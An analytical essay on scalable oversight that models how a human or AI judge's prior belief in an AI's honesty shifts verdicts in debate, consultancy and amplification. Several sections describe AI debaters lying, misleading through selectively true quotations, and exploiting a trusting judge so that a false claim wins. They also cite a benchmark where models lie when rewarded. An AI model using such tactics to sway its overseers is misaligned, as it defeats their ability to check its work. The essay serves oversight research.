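# How an overseer's belief about an AI's honesty affects verdicts in debate and amplification

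## How debate and amplification turn human judgement into a verdict

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Its best-known proposals are debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, and amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by combining AI answers to easier subquestions. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one AI. The judge, or overseer, may be a person or a weaker AI model, and usually already has some opinion of the AI. The judge's honesty prior is the probability they assign to the AI being honest before hearing any argument. This prior can decide the verdict when the arguments are inconclusive, or reverse the verdict that the arguments alone would have produced.

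### A supervisor who knows less

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the method trains a model merely to sound truthful.

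*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two ways an AI can know something its overseer does not. The AI may have data that the overseer lacks, just as Johann Galle's telescope let him see Neptune in September 1846, when other astronomers had only inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Or both may have the same data and the AI may interpret it better, as when a drone streams its laser range measurements to a person who cannot interpret them. In both cases the overseer cannot reward the AI for being right about the hidden fact, because the reward can depend only on the overseer's best guess about it. The protocols below are meant to improve that guess.

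### One question under four protocols

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a long payment program is correct or contains a fault. An AI has read the whole program, but the engineer only has time to read a few dozen lines. Whenever the AI quotes a line, a tool confirms that the line is in the program. Michael and colleagues used a similar setup with short stories instead of code. The arguers could read the story but the judges could not, and software verified that each quotation was verbatim. A round of debate could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story.

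In consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the AI has to defend. If the toss gives it "correct", the AI argues that the program is correct and quotes lines in support, the engineer asks questions, and after some rounds she accepts or rejects the answer. She sees only one side's case and the lines the AI chose. She can check that the quotations are genuine and that the argument follows from them, but she has to trust the AI that no unquoted line disproves it. She has good reason not to, because whatever she thinks of this AI in general, the toss makes it defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, and they chose the even split so that judges would begin at 50/50.

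In open consultancy, the AI chooses which side to argue, rather than having a coin toss decide. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, describes it as a training method in which the judge states how likely the chosen side is to be correct, and this probability becomes the AI's reward. After training, the side the AI chooses is the answer. The engineer sees the same kind of material as before and can check the same things, but the AI's choice may now also be evidence of which side is correct. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the model Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct side on 84% of the questions that came without a source text. A judge who knew that figure could do well on such questions by always agreeing with the model.

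Roger asks the judge not to do this. The judge should score the argument as if a coin had assigned the side, since a judge who always trusts the AI pays it the full reward every time, and training can then no longer correct it. So the method needs a judge who can set an honesty prior aside on purpose, which is a lot to ask of a person. It also needs the best argument for the true answer to be more convincing than the best argument for the false one. A commenter on Roger's post doubted that this holds when the judge hears only one side: an expert can give a layman a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and another that it is irrational, and the layman may accept whichever one he hears. (Kenton and colleagues use the name "open consultancy" more loosely, for any set-up in which the AI picks its side, with or without the training.)

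In debate, a second AI argues the other side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AIs see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one AI's win is the other's loss. In the engineer's case, Alice answers "correct" and Bob answers "faulty". Bob quotes a line that rounds each amount before adding it to the total. Alice replies that every amount is already a whole number of cents, and quotes the line that converts them. Bob then has to find an amount that skips the conversion, or give up the point.

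The engineer follows one thread of objection and reply down to a line she can read for herself, without reading the whole program. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot judge the moves but can count the score at the end, and the single game is evidence about all the games the players chose not to play. They also give an example in words, about choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's answer might have picked the wrong winner.

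Debate rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If so, telling the truth is an AI's best way to win. Irving and colleagues offer the claim as an empirical one, although they and others have proved versions of it for idealised judges. The engineer takes on trust everything that neither side disputes. When Alice makes five statements and Bob attacks one, the engineer tends to treat the other four as sound, which is reasonable only if Bob could have spotted an error in them and expected to gain by pointing it out. The engineer must also be open to the refutation. Irving and colleagues concede that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that works.

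In their design, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments instead assign the debaters opposing answers, and consultancy also uses assigned answers. Kenton and colleagues added open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses its answer and the other must argue against it.

Unlike debate, amplification has no opponent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method. The engineer would break her question into smaller ones, such as which functions write to the ledger and whether each of them locks it first. Copies of the AI answer these, and she combines their answers into a verdict on the program. The AI then trains on her combined answer and learns to answer questions of that size by itself, so she can move on to larger ones. At the start, the AI answers at random, so she is in effect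 working alone.

In amplification, the overseer sees her own subquestions and the replies. She can check whether the replies support the verdict, whether they contradict one another, and whether the smallest of them are right. She accepts or doubts each remaining reply according to her prior belief about the AI's honesty. Irving and colleagues say amplification depends on lying being harder than asking the question that exposes the lie, which is similar to debate's central claim. In amplification as first proposed, the overseer has to think of that question. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, but they used a fixed program in place of the person, so the results don't show how a human overseer's trust would behave.

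### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the standard by which to judge how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In the odds form, as set out in the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

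Suppose the engineer thinks the program is equally likely to be correct or faulty, which is odds of 1 to 1. An AI that is free to choose its answer reports "correct" and adds no argument. She believes this AI reports "correct" for 90% of correct programs and 30% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so her odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the program is correct.

Either of two changes to the example would keep her from reaching that verdict. If programs from this supplier are usually bad and she starts at 1 to 4, the same report brings her only to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If she starts at 1 to 1 but suspects that the AI reports "correct" 90% of the time whether or not the program is correct, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she stays at 50%. The prior odds reflect her opinion of the program and the likelihood ratio her opinion of the AI, but someone who knew only her verdict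 could not tell which of the two had produced it.

### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

The topic prior is the probability that the judge gives to the claim itself before hearing any argument. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and people with sceptical ones judge claims about the disease. The two groups differed in their topic priors, and the grouping did not take their views of AI into account. Michael and colleagues instead kept the topic prior near 50% by asking about obscure fiction. In 91% of their debates, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%.

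A belief that the model is generally honest is about the source, and it carries over from one question to the next. It may come from experience, from the developer's reputation, or from the job itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that a judge may assume the model is highly competent because someone is paying to have it evaluated. They connect such beliefs with automation bias, the tendency to take a machine's answer as correct and give too little attention to signs against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour whatever supports a view one already holds, whether about the topic or the machine.

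Believing that a model is generally honest is different from believing that a particular debater is the honest one. Suppose the engineer is 95% sure that the model tells the truth when left to itself. In a debate with assigned sides, this gives her no reason to trust Alice over Bob, because both are copies of the same model and the rules require one of them to defend the false answer. If Alice argues that the program is correct and exactly one answer is true, then "Alice is defending the truth" and "the program is correct" are either both true or both false, and the engineer cannot consistently give them different probabilities. Any cue that makes Alice seem trustworthy therefore also makes the engineer more confident that the program is correct. Michael and colleagues noticed one such cue, that debaters defending the false answer often took longer to write, so they held back each speech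 until both were ready. Kenton and colleagues found that judge models often favoured an answer because of its position on the page, more so in debate than in the other protocols.

When the AI chooses its side, an overseer's general trust in the AI can affect the verdict. An engineer who trusts the model and knows that Alice is the protagonist has a reason to favour Alice before reading the debate. The judge models in Kenton and colleagues' open protocols had no such reason, because the researchers built those protocols by selecting sessions in which the assigned side happened to match the model's own choice. Recchia and colleagues' participants, by contrast, knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

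### Honest is not the same as correct

An honest AI, in the sense that matters for the honesty prior, reports what it believes. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give three definitions that keep the matter clear: a system is honest if it says only what it believes, truthful if it says (almost) only what is true, and undeluded if it believes (almost) only what is true. Friedl and colleagues put the first of these into mathematics. Asked for the value of an unknown Y, an AI answers honestly when it gives a value y such that

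Pr(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the AI observes) for every other value y′,

with the probabilities taken from the AI's own model of the world. If that model is wrong, the honest answer can be wrong too. An engineer who is certain of the AI's honesty still has to ask how often the AI is mistaken about programs like this one.

Competence and honesty also diverge in measurements. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models a factual question neutrally to find out what they believed, then put them in a situation that rewarded a false statement. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief. Across the 27 models tested, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but tended to score lower on honesty. Competence is therefore a poor reason for a high honesty prior. *The Singapore Consensus on Global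 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also acknowledges a practical limit, which is that researchers have no working test to tell a lie from a mistake when they cannot find out what a model believes.

An AI that always says what it believes can still mislead. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow the example of Mary, whose new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. An AI that quotes only the tidy parts of a program misleads the engineer in the same way, and a high prior that the AI is honest, in the narrow sense of saying what it believes, does not protect her from this.

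The meaning of "honest" varies, so readers need to check how it was used in any result about "honest" AIs. Experimenters often call the debater with the correct answer the honest one, regardless of what the model believes. In its 2025 sketch of a safety argument based on debate, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines honesty as giving correct answers.

For any of the four protocols, we can test whether the verdict depends on the judge's honesty prior by holding the question and the transcript fixed and varying only that prior. If Bob has led the engineer to a faulty line that she can read for herself, she should reject the program whether or not she thought the model was honest. If she accepted the program because Alice sounded sure and nobody objected, her opinion of the model may have largely determined the verdict.

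## Working out when a belief about the AI's honesty decides the verdict

An overseer can do this test on paper before she runs any protocol, using only her prior belief about the AI's honesty and the strength of the evidence she expects to see. The calculations below assume that the AI does not adapt its claims to what she thinks of it, and that she accepts a claim whenever she thinks it more likely true than false.

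### One adviser and one check

Suppose a single AI chooses its own answer, asserting the true one if it is honest and the false one if it is dishonest. The engineer gives the AI a probability h of being honest and initially considers the program equally likely to be correct or faulty. The AI then reports that the program is correct. It would do so with probability h if the program were correct and 1 − h if it were faulty, so the likelihood ratio is h/(1 − h), and the claim starts with probability h.

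If she does have an opinion about the program, she multiplies her odds that the program is good by her odds that the AI is honest. If the supplier's programs are usually bad (1 to 4) and she trusts the AI at 80% (4 to 1), the result is even odds. Honest mistakes also move the starting probability towards 50%. If the AI is wrong about one program in ten, a 95% honesty prior gives the claim a starting probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. The second term covers a dishonest AI that tries to assert a falsehood but accidentally tells the truth.

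The engineer now runs a check, such as an automated test. The check exposes a flaw in 80% of false claims and, wrongly, in 20% of true ones. A clean result is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable if the claim is true, and a flaw is 4 times as probable if the claim is false:

odds after a clean result = 4h/(1 − h)

odds after a flaw = h/(4(1 − h))

With h = 0.6, a clean result raises her confidence to 86% and a flaw lowers it to 27%, so she does what the check indicates. With h = 0.9, a flaw only lowers her confidence to 69%, so she accepts the claim anyway. With h = 0.1, a clean result only raises it to 31%, so she rejects the claim anyway. The verdict follows the check when the first expression is above 1 and the second is below 1, which happens when h is between 0.2 and 0.8, the harmless band. Two engineers with priors of 0.3 and 0.7 will differ in confidence but give the same verdict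 on every program.

When the engineer's prior is inside the band, she is right 80% of the time, however often the AI is honest. Above the band she always accepts, so she is right as often as the AI is honest, and below it she always rejects, so she is right as often as the AI is dishonest. A strong prior can improve her accuracy. If AIs like this one are honest 90% of the time, always accepting makes her right 90% of the time, compared with 80% if she follows the check. If they are honest half the time, always accepting lowers her accuracy from 80% to 50%, and no check result will change her verdicts.

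Realistic accuracy figures fall close to the edge of the band. In one of Kenton and colleagues' tests, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct side 84% of the time, so a judge who knew that figure would start just outside the band. In the first of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues used questions on which GPT-4 was known to be right 75% of the time. A judge who knew that would start at odds of 3 to 1 in the model's favor. If the 80/20 check then flagged a flaw, her confidence would fall to 43% and she would reject the claim. A slightly weaker check, one that flags 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones, would leave her at 56% even after it flagged a flaw, so she would go along with the model whatever the check found.

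For a check that flags a share d of false claims and a share f of true ones, the band runs

from (1 − d)/[(1 − d) + (1 − f)] to d/(d + f).

A check can overturn trust much more easily than distrust. Suppose it finds only half of all flaws but never raises a false alarm, because each flaw it reports is a line that the engineer can read and confirm. Then d = 0.5 and f = 0, and the band runs from one third to 1. A confirmed flaw overturns any trust short of certainty. A clean result only doubles the odds, because the check misses half the flaws, so it can't overturn distrust that starts below one third.

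The band also moves with the stakes. If paying out on a faulty program is nine times as bad as holding back a correct one, the engineer should accept a program only when more than 90% confident that it is correct. With the 80/20 check, the band runs from about 0.69 to 0.97. An engineer with no opinion of the AI now falls below it and rejects every program.

In amplification, the same calculation applies to the replies that the overseer cannot check herself, but she has to decide whether her prior is about the whole model or about each reply. Suppose the verdict needs ten unchecked replies all to be true, and she trusts the AI at 95%. If honesty belongs to the model as a whole, either all ten replies are true or none can be relied on, so she starts at 95%. If each reply has a separate 5% chance of being false, she starts at 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. One flaw from the 80/20 check overturns the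 verdict only in the second case.

### Adding more checks

A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, makes the evidence up to 16 times as probable under one answer as under the other. Any engineer with h above 1/17 now accepts after two clean results, and any engineer with h below 16/17 rejects after two flaws, so the harmless band widens to about 0.06 to 0.94.

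In the wider band, the prior is harmless in the sense that it cannot overrule two checks that agree. But when the checks disagree, which happens 32% of the time, they cancel out and the engineer falls back on her prior. The table compares an engineer with a neutral prior to one with h = 0.9, when the AI is honest half the time.

| Independent 80/20 checks | Priors that unanimous checks can overrule | Accuracy with h = 0.5 | Accuracy with h = 0.9 |
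|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.015 to 0.985 | 90% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.001 to 0.999 | 94% | 87% |

The second check doesn't help the neutral engineer, but it helps the trusting one a great deal. The third check helps the neutral engineer and slightly hurts the trusting one. The trusting engineer starts at odds of 9 to 1, so she rejects a claim only when flaws outnumber clean results by at least two. One check can't produce that margin, and two checks can only if both find a flaw. With three checks, two flaws and one clean result leave a margin of only one, so all three must find a flaw, and false claims get past her more often. More evidence eventually overcomes a wrong prior, but an added check doesn't always improve the verdicts.

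All of this requires the tests to be independent. Running the same test twice, or two tests that share a blind spot, still gives a ratio near 4, and an engineer who counts it as 16 will think her verdict no longer depends on her prior when it still does.

An overseer can also leave the honesty prior out of the decision. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a review in which a person questions one AI and keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that the check passes a false claim. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the rate of false acceptances she will tolerate.

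The 80/20 check passes 20% of false claims, so each pass multiplies the score by 5. For δ = 5% the score must reach 20, and two passes give 25. A false claim passes both checks 4% of the time, whatever the engineer thinks of the AI, but a true claim passes both only 64% of the time. Using this rule in effect means presuming every claim false until the checks show otherwise, which suits cases where false acceptance is the main worry. Zhang and colleagues also allow for the person's own mistakes. If the engineer can count on doing the check properly only 90% of the time, q rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 and she needs three passes, which gives a true claim a third chance to fail.

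The limit q has to hold however the AI answers. For example, suppose an AI says a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists the requirements in advance and checks one at random each time, so a schedule that breaks at least one of J requirements fails each check with probability at least 1/J. With 20 requirements, one pass is weak evidence, and it takes 59 passes to reach a 5% error rate.

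### Two debaters with assigned sides

When a coin assigns the sides, the engineer's general trust in the model gives her no reason to favour Alice over Bob. The coin toss has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she starts from what she already believed about the program. The same goes for consultancy with an assigned side.

Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as one who has neutral priors and does not know which side the model itself favours. The second condition matters as much as the first, because knowing the model's answer turns the engineer's trust in the model into an opinion about the program. If she has seen or can guess that answer, and believes the model is right 75% of the time, she enters the debate with odds of 3 to 1 in its favour.

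Even when she knows nothing of the model's own view, her general trust still affects the weight of statements that she cannot verify. Suppose Alice says that a second function corrects any rounding errors, and quotes no line. A sincere speaker would be in a position to say this about 80% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones. An insincere speaker would say it regardless. Let t be the probability that the speaker is sincere. The statement then appears with probability 0.8t + (1 − t) if the program is correct and 0.2t + (1 − t) if it is faulty, which gives a discounted likelihood ratio of

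(0.8t + 1 − t)/(0.2t + 1 − t).

The ratio is 4 at t = 1, but it falls to 2.9 at t = 0.9, 1.5 at t = 0.5, and 1.07 at t = 0.1, where the statement is almost no evidence. Even a statement that a sincere speaker could make only if the claim were true has a ratio of at most 1/(1 − t), because an insincere speaker would also make it if the claim were false. A judge who gives a speaker an even chance of being sincere (t = 0.5) should therefore never let a single unverified statement more than double the odds.

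Adding more statements hardly helps if sincerity belongs to the speaker and not to each statement separately. If t is the probability that the speaker is sincere, n independent statements of this kind have a joint likelihood ratio of (0.8ⁿt + 1 − t)/(0.2ⁿt + 1 − t). At t = 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 for one statement, 1.58 for two, 1.5 for three and 1.33 for five. Multiplying the single-statement ratios would wrongly give 7.6 for five statements. The ratio falls after two statements because a sincere speaker would sometimes have to admit that a reassuring fact was missing, so an unbroken run of good news suggests that the speaker would give it whether or not it was true.

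The engineer may doubt the formula's assumption that t is the same on both sides of the debate. She may think a debater with the true answer has no need to lie, while one with the false answer always will. The statement then appears for 80% of correct programs and 100% of faulty ones. Its ratio is 0.8, so Alice's reassurance counts slightly against her.

Verified quotations escape the discount. When a tool confirms that a line is in the program, Alice's sincerity has no bearing on whether the line exists, and the engineer can give it whatever weight its content deserves. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, use a distinction that fits this case. A doctor who says that a patient has a disease is offering her own word as the evidence. A doctor who reports that a blood test shows a raised marker is passing on evidence from somewhere else, and the only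 worry about her is whether she passes it on faithfully. The quotation tool removes that worry. (It does not remove the worry that Alice chose which lines to quote.)

Trust can therefore still decide a symmetric debate when one side has verified evidence and the other has an unverified answer to it. Suppose Bob quotes a line that appears in 80% of faulty programs and 20% of correct ones, which lowers the engineer's odds that the program is correct from 1 to 1 to 1 to 4. Alice replies, without a quotation, that another part of the program makes the line harmless. A sincere speaker could say this about 90% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones. Alice needs a ratio above 4 to win. If t is the engineer's probability that a debater is sincere, the discounted ratio is (1 − 0.1t)/(1 − 0.9t), which exceeds 4 only when t is above 6/7, or about 0.86. After reading the same transcript, an engineer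 who thinks debaters are sincere 95% of the time accepts the program, and one who thinks they are sincere 75% of the time rejects it. If Alice can quote a line that supports her reply, both engineers accept.

### A proposer and a critic

In open debate, the AI that chooses its answer (the proposer) is in the same position as the single adviser, so the engineer's honesty prior is again the starting probability of the claim. Its opponent (the critic) would have objected to any answer, so the mere fact that it objects has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not offset the prior. The same happens when the first speaker takes the answer it likes and the second gets what is left, and the judge will reasonably expect the first speaker to be the honest one.

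The table shows an engineer who gives the model a 95% chance of being sincere when it picks its own answer, but only a 50% chance when it is arguing to win. Each entry is her probability that the claim is true. The flaw and the objection would each be as strong as the 80/20 check if she could take them at face value.

| Protocol | Before any argument | After one verified flaw | After one unverified objection |
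|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser that chooses its answer | 95% | 83% | no opponent to raise it |
| Debate with assigned sides | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Proposer and critic | 95% | 83% | 93% |

The critic needs three verified flaws to bring the engineer's confidence in the proposer's position below 50%, whereas a debater with an assigned side needs one. Unverified objections are almost useless. An unverified statement can't have a likelihood ratio above 1/(1 − t), where t is the engineer's probability that the critic is sincere. Since the odds favor the proposer 19 to 1, she would have to be about 95% sure of the critic's sincerity before even a perfect objection could overturn them. But because she trusts the proposer, she has strong reason to think the critic is defending a falsehood. A proposer and a critic are still better than a lone adviser, because the critic can find flaws the engineer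 would have missed, but the debate format alone does not correct for her trust in the proposer. Hiding which AI chose first returns the odds to 1 to 1, provided she can't work it out from the speeches.

The economics paper *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a similar contest. A judge must choose between an expert, who knows a number between −1 and 1, and a quack, who knows nothing about it. The judge has her own estimate of the number, which is off by at most ε, so she can rule out any answer further than ε from it. When only one answer is plausible, she knows who the expert is. When both are plausible and she began with equal trust in the two speakers, she has no reason to prefer either.

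They then let the judge favour one speaker from the start. If the other speaker's chance of being the expert, divided by the favourite's, is no more than 1 − 2ε, the favourite wins whenever his answer is plausible, whatever his rival says. With ε = 0.25, that happens once the judge gives the favourite a two-thirds chance of being the expert. This is much lower than the 95% in the table, so it takes little favouritism to decide the verdict when the judge can only rule out plainly wrong answers. The favourite still loses when she knows his answer is impossible, because her knowledge never rules out a true answer.

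The judge's prior in this model is correct, so she is not making a mistake. Hörner and Onuchic find that the more she knows in advance about who the expert is, the less often she picks the wrong speaker. As with the single adviser, the prior does harm only when it is wrong, and the second speaker cannot then undo that harm by giving a better answer.

### Revising trust and the verdict together

So far, the engineer's trust has been a number she starts with, but in practice she also learns about the AI from what it says. With the single adviser this happens automatically, since the claim is true exactly when the AI is honest. An engineer who starts at h = 0.6 and sees a flaw ends up with a 27% probability that the claim is true and the same probability that the AI is honest.

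A model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003 separates the two beliefs. Merdes and colleagues set it out and test it. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one reports at random and says "correct" with probability a, whatever the facts. Let p be the topic prior and r the prior probability that the source is reliable, and treat the two as independent. After a report of "correct", Bayes' rule gives

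probability that the claim is true = p[r + (1 − r)a] / [pr + (1 − r)a]

probability that the source is reliable = pr / [pr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose two engineers both begin with r = 0.5, and a = 0.5. The first thinks the program is probably correct (p = 0.8), and the second thinks it probably isn't (p = 0.2). The AI says "correct". The first engineer's belief that the program is correct rises from 80% to 92%, and trust in the AI rises from 50% to 62%. The second engineer's belief that the program is correct also rises, from 20% to 43%, but her trust in the AI falls from 50% to 29%. In this model, hearing "correct" raises an engineer's trust whenever p is greater than a, meaning that she thought the program was more likely to be correct than a coin-tosser was to say "correct".

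Both engineers have acted rationally. A thermometer that reads 60 degrees in a cool room is probably broken, and a source that makes implausible claims is more likely to be unreliable. Each engineer is also right to apply her revised trust in the AI to the next program. If the same AI says that program is correct, the first engineer's odds that it is correct rise by a factor of 4.2, and the second's by only 1.8.

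But this makes a prior confirm itself. Suppose the AI says "correct" about three different programs in a row, and each engineer keeps her usual opinion of the supplier. The first engineer's trust in the AI climbs from 50% to 62%, 72% and 80%, while the second's falls from 50% to 29%, 14% and 6%. These figures are the same whether all three programs were sound or all three were faulty, because neither engineer has found out and each has only compared the AI's answers with her own expectations. If the second engineer learns that the first program was correct, her trust rises from 50% to 67% instead of falling to 29%.

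Merdes and colleagues simulated judges that each received ten reports from one source and revised their trust in it after every report. The sources ranged from ones that always lie to ones that never do. When the judges began with no information about the claim, they were hardly more accurate than a judge that kept its trust fixed at 0.66. None of them recognised a consistent liar if they started with mild trust, because a liar who sticks to a story is as consistent as an honest source. Telling the judges how often such claims are true in general helped somewhat, but large errors remained. The result suggests that an overseer should not expect to learn whether an AI is honest just by listening to it, and that she also needs some questions whose correct answers she will find out.

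They also argue that the reliability prior, unlike the topic prior, does not wash out as reports accumulate. This claim is too strong for a source that answers by coin toss when it is unreliable. Ten reports of "correct" about one program would take an engineer with 10% trust in the source from even odds to 99%, because ten identical tosses are so improbable. The argument does hold for the kind of source that matters here, an AI that always says "correct" when it is unreliable (a = 1). Ten reports from that AI provide no more evidence than one. The engineer with 10% trust stays at 53%, and another with 90% trust stays at 91%, however often they ask.

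### Counting the same agreement twice

The calculation goes wrong when a judge uses a report to revise her trust in the source, and then uses the revised trust to weigh the same report. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this pre-screening. The first engineer hears "correct", raises her trust from 50% to 62%, and weighs the report using the higher figure. She arrives at 94% instead of the correct 92%. The second engineer lowers her trust to 29% before weighing the report, and arrives at 31% instead of 43%. The gap between them is now 63 points, when it should be 49. Each engineer has counted her opinion of the program twice, first as her topic prior and again through her revised trust in the AI.

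Hsiaw and Cheng show that this error alone can make people disagree for a long time, even if they all make it, start with the same priors and see the same information. They need only meet the experts in a different order or form different first impressions of the experts' credibility. In an earlier draft, they add that too little trust is hard to undo. The second engineer's case shows why this is plausible. When she discounts a report, it changes her view of the program less, and she uses that view to judge the next report.

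A related error comes from updating one step at a time on the same question. Suppose the engineer starts at 50% on both the program and the AI, asks about the program in three separate sessions, and hears "correct", "correct", "faulty". In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source never contradicts itself, so this source must be unreliable, and she should be back at 50% on the program. If she instead revises both beliefs after each answer and treats the results as independent priors for the next, she finishes at 69%, or at 67% if "faulty" comes first. Merdes and colleagues trace such order effects to the step-by-step method's treatment of the claim and the source's reliability as independent, which they no longer are once a report has come in. A judge can avoid the error by keeping all the answers and working out the verdict from the original priors in one calculation. Few people could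 do that in their heads during a debate, but a judge who writes her priors down beforehand can do it afterwards.

There is also the question of whether the engineer's own opinion deserves to be the yardstick. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, study people who judge sources over many questions by how well the reports match their own reasoning. If that reasoning is noisy but unbiased, and the person knows how noisy it is, she eventually learns exactly how accurate each source is. Trusting the sources that agree with her is then a sound method. If her reasoning has a bias that she doesn't know about, her trust settles at

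trust = true accuracy of the source + (her bias × the source's bias)/(accuracy of her own reasoning),

where each quantity is a correlation, with the truth in the case of accuracy and with some slant in the case of bias. Suppose that her own accuracy is 0.2 and her bias 0.1. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 gets a trust of 0.6. A source with half that accuracy and a strong slant of 0.7 in her direction gets 0.3 + 0.07/0.2 = 0.65, and she prefers it.

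The division by her own accuracy is the worrying part for oversight. When her reasoning is poor, even an excellent source will agree with her only slightly more often than chance, so she has to treat that small excess as a strong sign of quality. But a small bias that she and the source share produces the same excess. These protocols are designed for an overseer who knows much less than the AI, which is the case where the division magnifies her biases most.

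People also trust sources in ways that these models would not justify. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people for the figure that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below, on matters such as crime and immigration, and then gave them a message that their figure was too high or too low. Since they considered both messages equally likely to be true, neither was evidence about whether the source was truthful. They nonetheless trusted the source more when the message suited their politics. The UCI School of Social Ecology describes a study in which political agreement affected trust in experts more than twice as much as credentials did. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their view of abortion as much as a medical doctor whose view they did not know. A judge who behaves like this in a debate may favor the debater whose views they find more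 agreeable before either has quoted a line, and then give every unverified statement a weight that has nothing to do with the program.

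## Checking whether the formal guarantees survive a biased overseer

Theorists have proved that debate can lead a weak judge to the right answer on very hard problems, but their theorems contain no term for the judge's trust in the debaters. To find out how a biased prior about the debaters' honesty affects each theorem, we have to find where the human judge appears in the mathematics and substitute a judge with that prior.

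### A judge who makes no mistakes

Irving and colleagues proved the earliest of these theorems in 2018. They replace the human with H, a fast algorithm that reads a question q and a finished debate and outputs 1 if Alice wins. If both debaters play perfectly and Alice speaks first, she wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

The formula is true when Alice has an opening x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer x₂, and so on until the debate ends in her favour. The theorem covers every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For each problem, some fast H makes the formula give the right answer.

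The theorem lets the designer choose the judge, but a human overseer already has her own beliefs. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they model judges as "limited but free of error". If a judge H′ sides with Alice whenever a debate ends in doubt, perfect play solves the problem defined by H′'s verdicts, which may not be the one the designer intended.

One of their examples shows that a very small difference between H and H′ can change who wins. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number. She splits her count between the lower and upper halves of the range, Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and they repeat this until one number is left, which the judge tests. Suppose the judge mistakes a single composite number for a prime. Alice can then overstate the total by one and, at every split, put the surplus in the half that contains that number. Bob can only dispute that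 half, because the other count is correct, so he ends up at the number the judge gets wrong and loses. If the judge instead mistakes one prime for a composite, Bob can steer an honest Alice to it and win.

A judge who can run the primality test herself won't make either mistake, however much she trusts Alice. Her prior matters only where a debate ends in a claim she can't check, and there it does more damage than random mistakes would. For a lie to succeed, the judge has to err after every reply Bob could make. Suppose Bob has ten good refutations and the judge wrongly dismisses each one 10% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she dismisses all ten once in ten billion cases. But if one judge in ten trusts Alice so much that she dismisses every refutation, and the other nine dismiss none, the lie succeeds 10% of the time.

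Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. They leave open whether people are above it. The two judges in the last example have the same error rate on each refutation, so we can't tell from that rate alone which side of the threshold a judge is on.

### Human answers as the definition of correct

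*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explicitly includes human judgement in its theorem. A task is a set of written instructions, M, and some steps require a human judgement, such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw. An oracle, 𝒪, supplies these judgements. One debater, Alice, carries out the instructions and writes down every step. The other, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

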